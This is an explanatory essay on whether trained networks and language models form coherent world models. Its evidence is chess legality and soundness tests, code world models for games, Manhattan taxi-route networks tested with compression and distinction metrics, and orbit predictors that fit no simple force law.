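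Marcus thinks language models get through the opening by repeating common sequences of moves. White has 20 possible first moves, and books and databases cover the usual replies. By the middle of a game there are billions of possible positions, too many for memorized sequences to cover. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist whom Marcus consulted, got OpenAI's o3 to play illegally after four moves in one game and six in another. In one position, o3 tried to capture with a pawn that was shielding its king from the black queen. In *gpt 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming*, Marcus added that Acher had found GPT-5 still had trouble following the rules.

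These examples show that a model can state a rule without applying it reliably, but not how often this happens or why. ChatGPT might have lost track of where the knight was, or it might have tracked the board correctly and still misapplied the rule.

### Illegal moves and playing strength in 2026

The newest figures come from an independent leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. Each model receives the current board in two text formats and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves and no chess tools. After an illegal move it gets one retry, and a second illegal move loses the game. In mid-November 2026, the leaderboard included these results:

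| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | Games | Moves legal on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 2124 | 6 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 1783 | 4 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (high), from April 2026 | 378 | 38 | 97.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025 | 345 | 48 | 92.8% |

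The ratings approximate those for slow games on the chess website Lichess. A program that picks legal moves at random has a fixed rating of 400, so GPT-5.5 was no better than random play, while the best current models play like strong club players. Most models have played few games, and the top model's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2038 to 2449, but the improvement is far too large to be noise. Acher's 2025 remark that general reasoning models showed no apparent progress in chess is out of date.

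The remaining errors still matter over a whole game, in which an ordinary chess program would never attempt an illegal move. If errors were independent, GPT-6 Astra would attempt at least one illegal move in about 18 percent of games in which it made 40 moves, and Claude Fable 5.2 would do so in about 52 percent.

These games mostly start and develop in familiar ways. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested what happens when positions become stranger. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

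- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- Nearly familiar positions came from playing 20 random legal half-moves from the usual start. (A half-move is one move by one player.)
- Scrambled positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The models saw each position as a line of text. They had no list of legal moves, no tools and no second attempt, and they ran at their lowest reasoning settings. They gave illegal answers at these rates:

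| Model | Familiar | Nearly familiar | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning also failed in at least 70 percent of scrambled positions. Nearly half of Claude's illegal answers weren't in valid chess notation, but the overall pattern held when the researchers scored the moves in a second notation.

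The rules for moving pieces are the same in scrambled positions as in familiar ones, so a model that applied them generally should not go from almost no illegal moves to mostly illegal ones, though scrambled positions may be harder in other ways. This increase in illegal moves is better evidence for Marcus's view than a single odd game, at least for models that answer without much reasoning. GPT-5 made substantially fewer illegal moves when it reasoned for longer, but it used about 17,000 word fragments on an average scrambled position, compared with 3,400 on a familiar one. The leaderboard's newer models mostly reason at length too, but their high scores don't show how they would handle scrambled positions.

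### Losing the board, or failing to use it

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) removed one cause of illegal moves by letting models request the current board and a complete list of legal moves. The models received no history of the game and had three attempts at each step to give a valid response. Against an opponent that moved at random, models without special training in reasoning still lost 72 percent of games by failing to follow the instructions, compared with 24 percent for reasoning models. In games against a chess engine, o3 on its low setting earned a rating of only about 758.

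A model that can look up the legal moves doesn't need to track the board internally to avoid illegal ones, because it only has to copy a move from the list in the right format. Some failures in chess tests are therefore failures to follow a procedure, and provide little evidence about world models.

But models also had trouble working out positions and legal moves. In *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), some questions gave a model a starting position and up to 15 half-moves and asked for the resulting position. Others asked for all the legal moves of a piece. The researchers found persistent weaknesses in this basic category, as well as in tactics and judgment.

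A model can also play well and describe the board badly, the reverse of Marcus's example. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave models a position as text and a move, and asked them to explain the move to a club player. They split each explanation into small claims, such as "the queen attacks the bishop on b4," and had GPT-5.4 check them with chess software. Without tools, 22.0 percent of GPT-5.4's own checkable claims were wrong. With tools to look up pieces, attacks and legal moves, the share fell to 9.2 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 10.0 percent wrong without tools, although the leaderboard rates it at 2178 on its high setting, with 99.7 percent of its moves legal.

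The tools gave the models an explicit board to consult, which more than halved GPT-5.4's errors. Some errors remained because the model still had to choose what to look up and interpret the answer.

### Soundness: no illegal move in any game

The tests so far measure how often models make mistakes on some sample of positions. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested a stronger property, soundness. A model is sound if it never produces an illegal move after any legal sequence of moves. Let s be a legal sequence, W(s) the set of moves the rules allow next, and m(s) the move the model chooses. The model is sound if

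m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal s where W(s) is not empty.

The last condition leaves out finished games. A sound model doesn't have to play well, and it may ignore many legal moves. A sound model that can also produce every legal sequence is complete. Theorists have shown that learners cannot in general achieve both properties from examples alone, but that soundness is possible in principle under reasonable assumptions.

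Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks, each with 86 million weights, on lists of moves such as "e2e4" (from square e2 to square e4), without giving them the board positions. They trained one network for each pairing of six game collections with four training objectives. Three collections held random legal games, and the other three held strong tournament games, games by the chess engine Stockfish, and ordinary human games from Lichess.

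The standard objective was to predict the next part of a move. A second objective trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal options, so that it could distinguish illegal moves from legal but bad ones. The other two objectives each combined one of these with a linear board probe trained along with the network.

To look for illegal replies, the researchers built an adversary that plays White and makes only legal moves. In one version, it chooses the legal move a that maximizes

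Σ M(b | s, a), summed over all replies b that would be illegal after a.

M(b | s, a) is the probability the network gives to reply b. Suppose White has three legal moves, and the network would put 2, 5 and 30 percent of its probability on illegal replies to them. The adversary plays the third. The network may still reply legally, since it plays the move with the highest probability, but the adversary can try again on its next turn.

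Each network played 1,000 games from short openings in its own training data. A network failed a game if it made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. The table leaves out the networks with added probes, whose results were similar.

| Training games | Legal moves in test games, standard objective | Failures against random play, standard objective | Failures against adversary, standard objective | Failures against adversary, all-legal-moves objective |
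|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67.3% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 tournament | 96.4% | 82.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.8% | 14.9% | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.9% | 10.7% | 48.1% | 95.1% |

None of the networks was sound. In test games, 99.8 percent of the moves made by the Stockfish network with the standard objective were legal. It broke the rules in 15 percent of games against random moves, but in 64 percent against the adversary. Only the opponent's way of choosing among legal moves changed between these tests. An average from ordinary games would have been a poor guide to the network's behavior against an opponent looking for mistakes, just as KataGo's record against normal players did not reveal its vulnerability to the ring attack.

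The networks trained on large collections of real games failed least often, but partly because they tend to choose sensible moves, which lead to positions similar to those in the games they trained on. When games began with 30 random legal moves by each player, the Lichess network's failure rate against random play rose from 11 to 50 percent. Against the main version of the adversary, which looks for the most probable illegal reply, it rose from under 40 to 86 percent.

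Networks trained on large collections with the all-legal-moves objective often lasted longer, but many suddenly became unreliable after 150 half-moves, the length of the longest training games. A program that tracked the board should still be able to move a bishop correctly after that point. These late breakdowns probably account for many of the failures in the last column.

In about half of its failures against the main adversary, the standard network trained on 10 million random games wrongly declared the game over. This violates the definition of soundness, but a user might mind it less than an illegal capture. Among the other errors, networks often chose a piece that could not legally move, as o3 had done with its pawn. Such an error can come from misrepresenting the board or misapplying a rule.

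The main findings also held for 24 networks built like Meta's Llama models. All these networks are far smaller than GPT-6 Astra and worked without a visible board or written reasoning, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate those of current chatbots. The lesson about averages still applies, because it depends on how people test a model rather than on its size.

### A correct board that the network doesn't use

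Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the boards that probes read from these networks affected the networks' moves. They built another adversary, which chose the legal moves that made the probe misread the board most. If the network relied on the same board, this should have caused many illegal replies. The adversary increased the probe's errors, but it was often less effective than random play at causing illegal replies. Against the standard network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 54 percent of games, compared with 67 percent for random moves.

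When this adversary did cause an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board that the probe had read, at least in networks with large training sets. The clearest example is the Lichess network that was trained with its probe. The probe read almost every square correctly on ordinary test games, but the adversary that looked for illegal replies still succeeded in 42 percent of games.

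The researchers then calculated which changes to the final activations would most improve the probe's reading and which would most improve the next-move prediction. The two sets of changes were in almost perpendicular directions, so improving the probe's reading would barely affect the prediction, and vice versa. The researchers concluded that in most of the networks, the probed boards had no causal role in predicting moves.

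The result doesn't rule out that the networks used an internal board. The probes were applied only to the last layer, and a network may have finished using the board by then. They also labelled pieces as black or white, while Nanda found that Othello-GPT used "mine" and "yours." A probe with different labels, or in an earlier layer, might find a board that the networks rely on more. Even that board would be unreliable, because the networks still made illegal moves.

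### Letting the model write the rules

Another approach is to have the language model write down the rules and leave the choice of moves to a search program. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, developed a system of this kind at Google DeepMind. It works as follows:

1. **Observe.** The system plays a few complete games with random moves and records every position, legal move and reward.
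2. **Draft.** A language model receives these records and a written description of the rules. It writes a Python program with functions that list the legal moves, update the position after a move, detect the end of the game and give the result.
3. **Test.** The system turns each recorded step into tests. In Connect Four, for example, a record might show a disc falling to the bottom of an empty column. If the program leaves the disc at the top, the test fails.
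4. **Repair.** The language model gets the error message and rewrites the program. This continues until the program passes every test or the budget runs out.
5. **Plan.** A tree search, similar to those in specialized game programs, uses the finished program to try out moves and choose one.

The language model also writes functions that estimate who is winning, and the system keeps the one that does best in a tournament.

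Card games need one more function, because a player can't see the whole state. After an opponent raises in poker, for example, the function proposes a hidden hand and a sequence of events that could have led to the player's observations. The system tests this guess by running the sequence through the game program and checking that it produces the same observations. Passing shows that the guess is possible under the written rules, but not that its probability is correct. In some experiments, the system never saw the hidden cards, even in its practice games, so it had to rely on this test and couldn't check the full hidden state.

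Lehrach and colleagues compared the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. They used ten games, including four they had invented so that no model could have seen them in training. Five of the games involved hidden information. The system matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of an explicit model, because the system also had a search procedure that could use extra computation to play better. Direct play has also improved greatly since Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least in chess. But the system has a guarantee that stronger direct play doesn't provide: like AlphaZero, it can never make an illegal move, as long as the program's list of legal moves is correct. Legality then depends on the program rather than on the model's choice of each move, and people can read and test the program before a game starts.

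*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains smaller models to write game rules as programs, and *Mind-Studio* (2026) applies the approach to Atari games with hidden variables and random events. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the benefits of written programs over learned predictions include that they can be rerun exactly and checked. The main drawback it identifies is that each environment needs its own program.

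This approach partly satisfies both sides of the dispute. The system that plays has the kind of world model Marcus asks for, with a stable record of each piece and a rule that updates it after every move. But a trained network wrote that model, so engineers didn't have to encode each game by hand, as Lenat's staff did with common sense. People still supplied a description of the rules, and the correct answers for the tests came from the real game.

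### What the tests can miss

The most informative follow-up, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), examines whether a program that passes every test is good enough for planning. It was in the basic setting, where models from the GPT-5.4 family wrote programs for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four that passed all their tests. In Connect Four, a search using the program won 29 games to 1 against the same language model playing directly. For small games with complete descriptions, programs that passed the tests were also correct in the positions the search visited.

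Aguilar Martín then added a tiebreak to a small board game, based on material, meaning the pieces each side has left at the move limit. The tiebreak decided only 2.5 percent of random games, but about half of games between competent players. A program written from a description without this rule could pass every test if the random test games never triggered it. It was also correct on at least 98 percent of the positions the search visited. Over 4,800 games, however, the player without the rule scored only 40.4 percent, counting draws as half a win. A player with the true rules scored 49.5 percent against an identical opponent.

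The risk of missing a rule this way follows a simple formula:

expected harm = c × (1 − r)ᴺ

Here r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, N is the number of test games, and c is how much the missing rule lowers the player's score. If the games are independent, the probability that none of them triggers the rule is (1 − r)ᴺ. With r = 0.025, 20 games would miss the tiebreak about 60 percent of the time and 100 games about 8 percent. But if a rule came up in only one random game in 10,000, a test of 100 games would miss it 99 percent of the time.

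The language models were good at translating rules from English into code, but in these experiments they did not infer and add a rule that the description left out, even when Aguilar Martín gave them examples chosen to show that rule at work. Most of the explicit model's content came from people, which limits how much credit the trained network should get for it. This failure may not be general, because GPT-6 Astra wrote useful notes on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

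Once someone notices the omission, they can easily repair it by adding the tiebreak to the description. The language model can then write the rule into the program, where it applies in every position. KataGo's developer could not fix the ring weakness this way.

Choosing better tests makes faults more likely to be noticed. Aguilar Martín built a small hidden-information game called Beacon and gave a player a faulty function for inferring the hidden state. The function passed all 8,156 checks in 2,000 random games, but the player then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault, because competent play reached the situation in which the function was wrong. That method needs a trusted player that already knows the true game. A limited search for mistakes needed no such player and found the same fault after examining 17 positions,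 but the search can grow exponentially in larger games.

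## Manhattan taxi routes: valid directions without a correct map

A network might learn to give directions from past routes alone, without the street map that a navigation program needs. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a network also learns the map. They represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each stretch between two intersections as a street. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns in eight compass directions, such as "N, NE, E." The networks never saw coordinates or a map.

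The researchers built three training sets:

- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between the two ends of a real taxi ride.
- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million routes, computed the same way after randomly lengthening streets to imitate traffic.
- **Random walks:** 91 million routes that took a random legal turn at every intersection. The place where a walk stopped served as its destination.

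They trained a separate transformer on each set, with 89 million weights for shortest paths and 1.5 billion for each of the others. All three did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100 percent of their next turns were legal, and 96 to 99 percent of their complete routes between new pairs of places were valid. The shortest-path transformer found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. Linear probes read the car's current intersection from the activations with 91 to 99 percent accuracy.

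Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the map that each network's routes implied. They started with the real intersections and 6,400 generated routes between random pairs of places. Their algorithm added a real street whenever a route used one. If a route took a turn that didn't exist, the algorithm added a nonexistent street in that direction and chose the endpoint that let the route continue as long as possible. The map for the random-walk network had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would have to pass over neighboring streets. In one version, the algorithm couldn't fit 1,987 of the routes.

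A few random mistakes might also produce a strange map. To check this, the researchers took correct routes and mislabeled turns at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random. But this comparison doesn't rule out that the network had a correct map and lost track of where the car was.

### Why legal next steps are weak evidence

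Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect 4 to explain how nearly perfect turns can coexist with a poor map. The grid has seven columns and 1,000 rows. Two players alternate dropping discs into columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is illegal only if its column is already full.

Now take a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random. A column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, and it is full at only one of these 1,001 heights. The share of possible boards with no full column is therefore

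(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

Every move is legal on those boards, so the program names a legal column more than 99 percent of the time without keeping any record of the game.

Testing longer sequences of moves can reveal that a program doesn't track how many discs are in each column. Suppose column 1 has room for two more discs on one Connect Four board and three on another, and the other columns are nearly empty. Any single move is legal on both boards, so testing only the next move cannot reveal whether the program distinguishes them. But three drops in a row into column 1 are legal only on the second board.

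Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has captured all the rules if its set of legal next steps is exactly right after every possible sequence. The Connect 4 program shows that being right 99 percent of the time does not guarantee that a network has captured even most of them.

### The compression and distinction tests

A car that starts at the northwest corner of a city block with two-way streets on all four sides can reach the southeast corner by going "east, south" or "south, east". The same continuations are legal after either route. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The network fails if it accepts "west, north" after only one of the routes.

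The distinction test compares routes to different places. A car at either the northeast or the southeast corner can go west, but "west, south" is legal only from the northeast corner, and "west, north" only from the southeast corner. A network that distinguishes the two corners should accept each sequence after a route to the corner where it is legal and reject it after a route to the other.

This test gives two scores. *Recall* is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network treats as distinguishing. *Precision* is the share of continuations the network treats as distinguishing that truly are distinguishing. If the network treats five continuations as legal only from the northeast corner, and this is true of three of them on the real streets, its precision is 60 percent.

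In the taxi tests, two routes counted as reaching the same state only if they shared both a current intersection and a destination, because the destination determines when a route may end. Networks give every turn some probability, so the researchers counted a continuation as accepted only if each of its turns had a probability above 1 percent. For each compression pair, they sampled 30 continuations after one route and counted the pair as a failure if the network rejected any of them after the other route.

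| Training routes | Current intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The random-walk network almost always distinguished different states, but it failed on half of the compression pairs. The other two networks did badly on both tests.

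### Forced detours

To test whether this matters in use, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal ones. The replacement was either a random legal turn (a random detour) or the legal turn that the network rated least likely (an adversarial detour). The car could always reach its destination within the 100-move limit despite the detours. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid, by the chance of a detour at each turn.

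| Training routes | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

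In the 1 percent test, the researchers left the streets unchanged and gave the car a 1 percent chance of being forced off its route at each turn. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) incorrectly describes this as closing 1 percent of the streets. The training routes for the shortest-path network average about 38 turns, so about 68 percent of such rides would have no detour (0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68). That is close to the share that stayed valid, which suggests that a single forced turn usually made a route invalid.

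The training data helps explain this. A shortest path never includes a wrong turn followed by a recovery, so even one detour produced a kind of route that was absent from the network's training data. A navigation program with a street graph doesn't have this problem, because it can search for a new route from any intersection.

### Which situations the training data cover

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two original Othello-GPT networks. The one trained on random legal games scored 98 percent on compression, 99 percent on distinction precision and 100 percent on recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0, 65 and 27 percent. In ordinary play, both produced legal games about 100 percent of the time. With random detours at 10 percent of moves, the random-game network produced legal games 97 percent of the time and the championship network 5 percent.

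Vafa told MIT that random players make bad moves that champions avoid, so their games cover more of what the rules allow. The Othello comparison doesn't prove this, because the random-game network also trained on over a hundred times as many games. The taxi results are better evidence. The noisy-shortest-path network did far worse than the random-walk network, although it was just as large and processed more data in total (five passes through 1.7 billion symbols, compared with one pass through 4.7 billion). The variety of the data therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount.

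Records of skilled behavior, such as the routes of experienced drivers, may therefore be poor data for learning a world model, since they leave out most mistakes and recoveries. Random behavior isn't always enough either. Chess has far more positions than Manhattan has intersections, and even the network trained on 10 million random chess games failed nearly every soundness test against an adversary.

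### Missing map or lost location?

The scores depend on the 1 percent threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it to 0.01 percent, the random-walk network's compression score rose from 50 to 79 percent, while its distinction scores stayed at 97 percent or above. At 0.0001 percent, compression reached 99 percent, but distinction recall fell to 11 percent because the network accepted many illegal continuations. No threshold gave the network perfect scores, but it looks noticeably better at 0.01 percent than at 1 percent. The networks trained on shortest paths had distinction scores below 50 percent at every threshold, so the conclusion about them is more secure.

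Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) raise a more serious objection in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They averaged the random-walk network's activations at each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for that place. For 99.6 percent of intersections, these patterns identified the car's location at least 90 percent of the time. Linear probes could also predict which intersection a given turn would lead to, with 89 percent accuracy at intersections left out of the probes' training.

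They then tested whether the network uses this map. In 200 cases, they replaced the pattern for the car's location with the pattern for another intersection one move from the destination. The network then chose the turn that leads from the new location to the destination 93 percent of the time. It had never chosen that turn before the edit. This is similar to the evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal board.

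Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to interference between locations. The network stores more than 4,500 patterns in a small part of its activations, so many of them overlap. If the signal for the true location weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only there. This happened mostly when the car had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1 percent of situations in routes like the training ones met both conditions, compared with 5.4 percent in the map-reconstruction test, where they accounted for 57 percent of the failures.

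The compression score seems to measure more than whether the network represents two routes as leading to the same intersection. In each of 146 pairs of routes, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the routes fixed lowered the score from 98 to 17 percent. The network had represented the routes as leading to the same place, but it lost track of its location during the long continuations. Strengthening the correct location signal throughout raised the score from 52 to 69 percent, so a weak signal explains part of the problem but perhaps not all of it.

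The two networks trained on shortest paths did much worse in this analysis, with the patterns reliably identifying the location for only 13 and 17 percent of intersections. Vafa's probes had read locations from these networks far more accurately, so the exact figures depend on the method, but this analysis gives no evidence that either network had a good map.

An illegal turn can result from a wrong map or from losing track of the car's location. The difference would matter to an engineer, though not to a passenger, because training on more long rides might help a network that has the right map but loses track of the location. A navigation program stores the car's location as a single entry, so the entry for another intersection cannot interfere with it.

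### Training for a more coherent map

Results from these taxi networks, like those from the small chess networks, are weak evidence of how often a large language model would fail. The random-walk network had also made only one pass through its data. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that one pass was too few for performance to level off. After six passes of ordinary training, their network scored 65 percent on compression, compared with 50 percent for the original network. With random detours at 75 percent of turns, it produced valid routes 85 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the original.

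Teoh and colleagues also added a second task. A small helper network receives the main network's current activations, h, and the next turn, x, and has to predict the activations that follow:

ĥₜ₊₁ = p(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

An ordinary transformer can look back through the whole list of turns. The extra task trains it to keep everything relevant in its current activations. After training, the main network works without the helper. This method raised the compression score to 71 percent and the share of valid routes with detours to 95 percent, although training the network to predict several future turns worked equally well for detours.

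When Beckmann and colleagues tried the method on a smaller network, the accuracy of their street probes, which measure the internal map, rose from 82 to 95 percent, but compression, which measures behavior, rose only from 52 to 56 percent.

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) report that training a model to predict several turns ahead can make it link places that no street connects. Suppose the training routes are A→C→E and B→D→E. Because C and D both lead to E, learning to predict E two steps ahead can also strengthen the link from A to D, even though no such street exists. Zhong and colleagues reduce this effect by pulling each long-range prediction toward the network's activations after it reads the true intermediate turns.

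On the shortest-path routes, their method raised compression from 11 to 14 percent and the share of routes that were valid with 1 percent detours from 69 to 73 percent, but it lowered distinction precision from 36 to 29 percent. Better training objectives may help a network organize what is in its data, but these small gains suggest they do not make up for data that lack wrong turns and recoveries.

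### Language models as simulators

Large language models can fail compression tests too. Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" imply the same seating, so a model should accept the same further statements after either one. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but passed only 21 percent of compression tests. GPT-4 is now an old model. Researchers have since used a more practical test of whether a language model can simulate a world while another system acts in it.

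The results from December 2025 were fairly favorable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 7 and 8 billion weights on records of actions and their results in five text environments. The 7-billion-weight model's predictions of the environment's next response were exactly right 99.9 percent of the time in a household world and 98.6 percent in a world of science experiments. The figure was 79 percent on a shopping site, where search results are much harder to predict.

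The researchers also let AI agents complete tasks inside the simulated worlds, then replayed their actions in the real environments. In the household world, the replayed actions succeeded on average 96 percent as often as agents working directly in the real environment, but on the shopping site they succeeded only 67 percent as often. For one agent, the shopping figure rose from 56 to nearly 100 percent when the simulation began with real search results. These ratios compare only success rates, so they can leave out errors in details that a task didn't depend on.

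Varied training data also helped here. A simulator of the science world trained only on the actions of GPT-4o, a fairly capable agent, worked badly for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's replayed actions succeeded about half as often as its direct ones. When the simulator was trained on the same amount of data from four different agents, they succeeded 81 percent as often.

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reported less favorable results. In one task, a program stored an explicit record of a world, and a language model had to update it as a story unfolded. If a courier brings a key card to a gate and a guard opens the gate with it, the model has to record that the courier gave the guard the card, even if the story doesn't mention the handover. Eight models met an average of 68 percent of the causal requirements when the world came with its objects and rules, but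 only 36 percent when they had to create these themselves. A stable, readable record of the world can still be wrong if the system that updates it makes mistakes. The eight models did not include the strongest ones from Anthropic or OpenAI, and a language model did part of the scoring.

In a second task, models predicted how a world would change under fixed rules. A score of 1 meant they predicted every change and nothing else. With the rules written out, their average score fell from 0.68 early in a run to 0.44 at the end. With only vague descriptions of the rules, it fell from 0.27 to 0.04, but this drop is weaker evidence about the models because the descriptions left out details needed to calculate exact values. When models instead chose actions and saw the true state after each one, their scores barely fell even with vague descriptions, from 0.43 to 0.39.

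## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's law

Unlike a street map, which describes one city, a physical law can cover situations that nobody has recorded. Planetary motion is a useful test of whether a network learns such a law, because people have found two ways to predict it and only one works beyond familiar orbits.

In the early 1600s, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. To predict a planet's position this way, you fit an ellipse to its past positions and continue along the curve. Isaac Newton later worked out the force that bends the path. By his law of gravitation, the pull between two bodies is

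F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Since acceleration is force divided by mass, the planet's mass cancels out, and a star of mass M accelerates the planet toward itself at GM/r².

### One step of an orbit

Put a star at (0, 0), choose units in which GM = 1, and let a planet circle the star at a distance of 1. Suppose we record its position every 0.2 units of time, and the last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). The next one follows from these two:

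1. Without any force, the planet would repeat its last movement, (0.020, 0.199), and reach (1.020, 0.199).
2. The star is at distance 1, so it accelerates the planet by 1/1² = 1 toward itself, which is (−1, 0).
3. This changes the next position by the acceleration times the square of the time step: (−1, 0) × 0.2² = (−0.04, 0).
4. The predicted position is (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true circle to three decimal places.

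An ellipse fitted to the earlier positions gives the same answer. But suppose a second star of the same mass appears at (3, 0). It is at distance 2 from the planet, so it pulls the other way with an acceleration of 1/2² = 0.25. The total acceleration is now (−0.75, 0), and the predicted position is (0.985, 0.199). The old ellipse still gives an x-coordinate of 0.980, because it was fitted to positions from before the new star appeared. The force calculation needs only one more term to include the star. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out that the same law also covers cannonballs and tides.

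### Training a network on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network received the planets' positions at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets stayed where they were.

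The simulation left out the pulls between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. A program that fitted ellipses and one that calculated forces would have made the same predictions, and nothing in the training favored the force law.

### The inductive bias probe

Since accuracy on orbits could not distinguish the two methods, Vafa and colleagues examined the network's inductive bias by testing how it learned something new from a few examples. Their test, the inductive bias probe, has four steps:

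1. Choose a candidate world model, which specifies the state behind each input. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make up a small task whose answers depend only on the state, such as a weighted sum of those numbers.
3. Train a copy of the network further on 100 examples of this task, and collect its answers for new inputs.
4. Repeat this with 100 tasks. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar answers, as they do from a comparison program that receives the state directly.

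The orbit network did badly. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

Unlike the probes used on Othello-GPT, this test doesn't depend on how the network encodes the state internally. Researchers still have to propose a world model to test, and a bad result doesn't reveal what the network has learned instead.

Vafa and colleagues guessed that their Othello networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When they trained a network further to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. The original training on Othello moves still helped with new tasks. A transformer that had it learned to identify which color had more discs with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for one that started from random weights. A poor result on the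 probe therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing about the board.

### Five force laws

The researchers also trained the orbit network to predict the force. They started with the planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points. The network's predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, they applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. They ran it on five random samples, which they called galaxies:

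| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. When the researchers gave a simple comparison program the true state, the same procedure recovered Newton's law in every sample.

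Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. It seems more likely that no simple law describes its predictions, because the formulas differ so much even though all five samples came from the same test set and the same trained network.

The comparison program also received the masses, which gave it an unfair advantage. A light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the network could not have worked it out from the positions. To partly make up for this, the network's training included two true force values from each test system. A repeat of the experiment used pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be inferred from their motion around each other. The resulting force law was F ∝ m₁ / exp(r), which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

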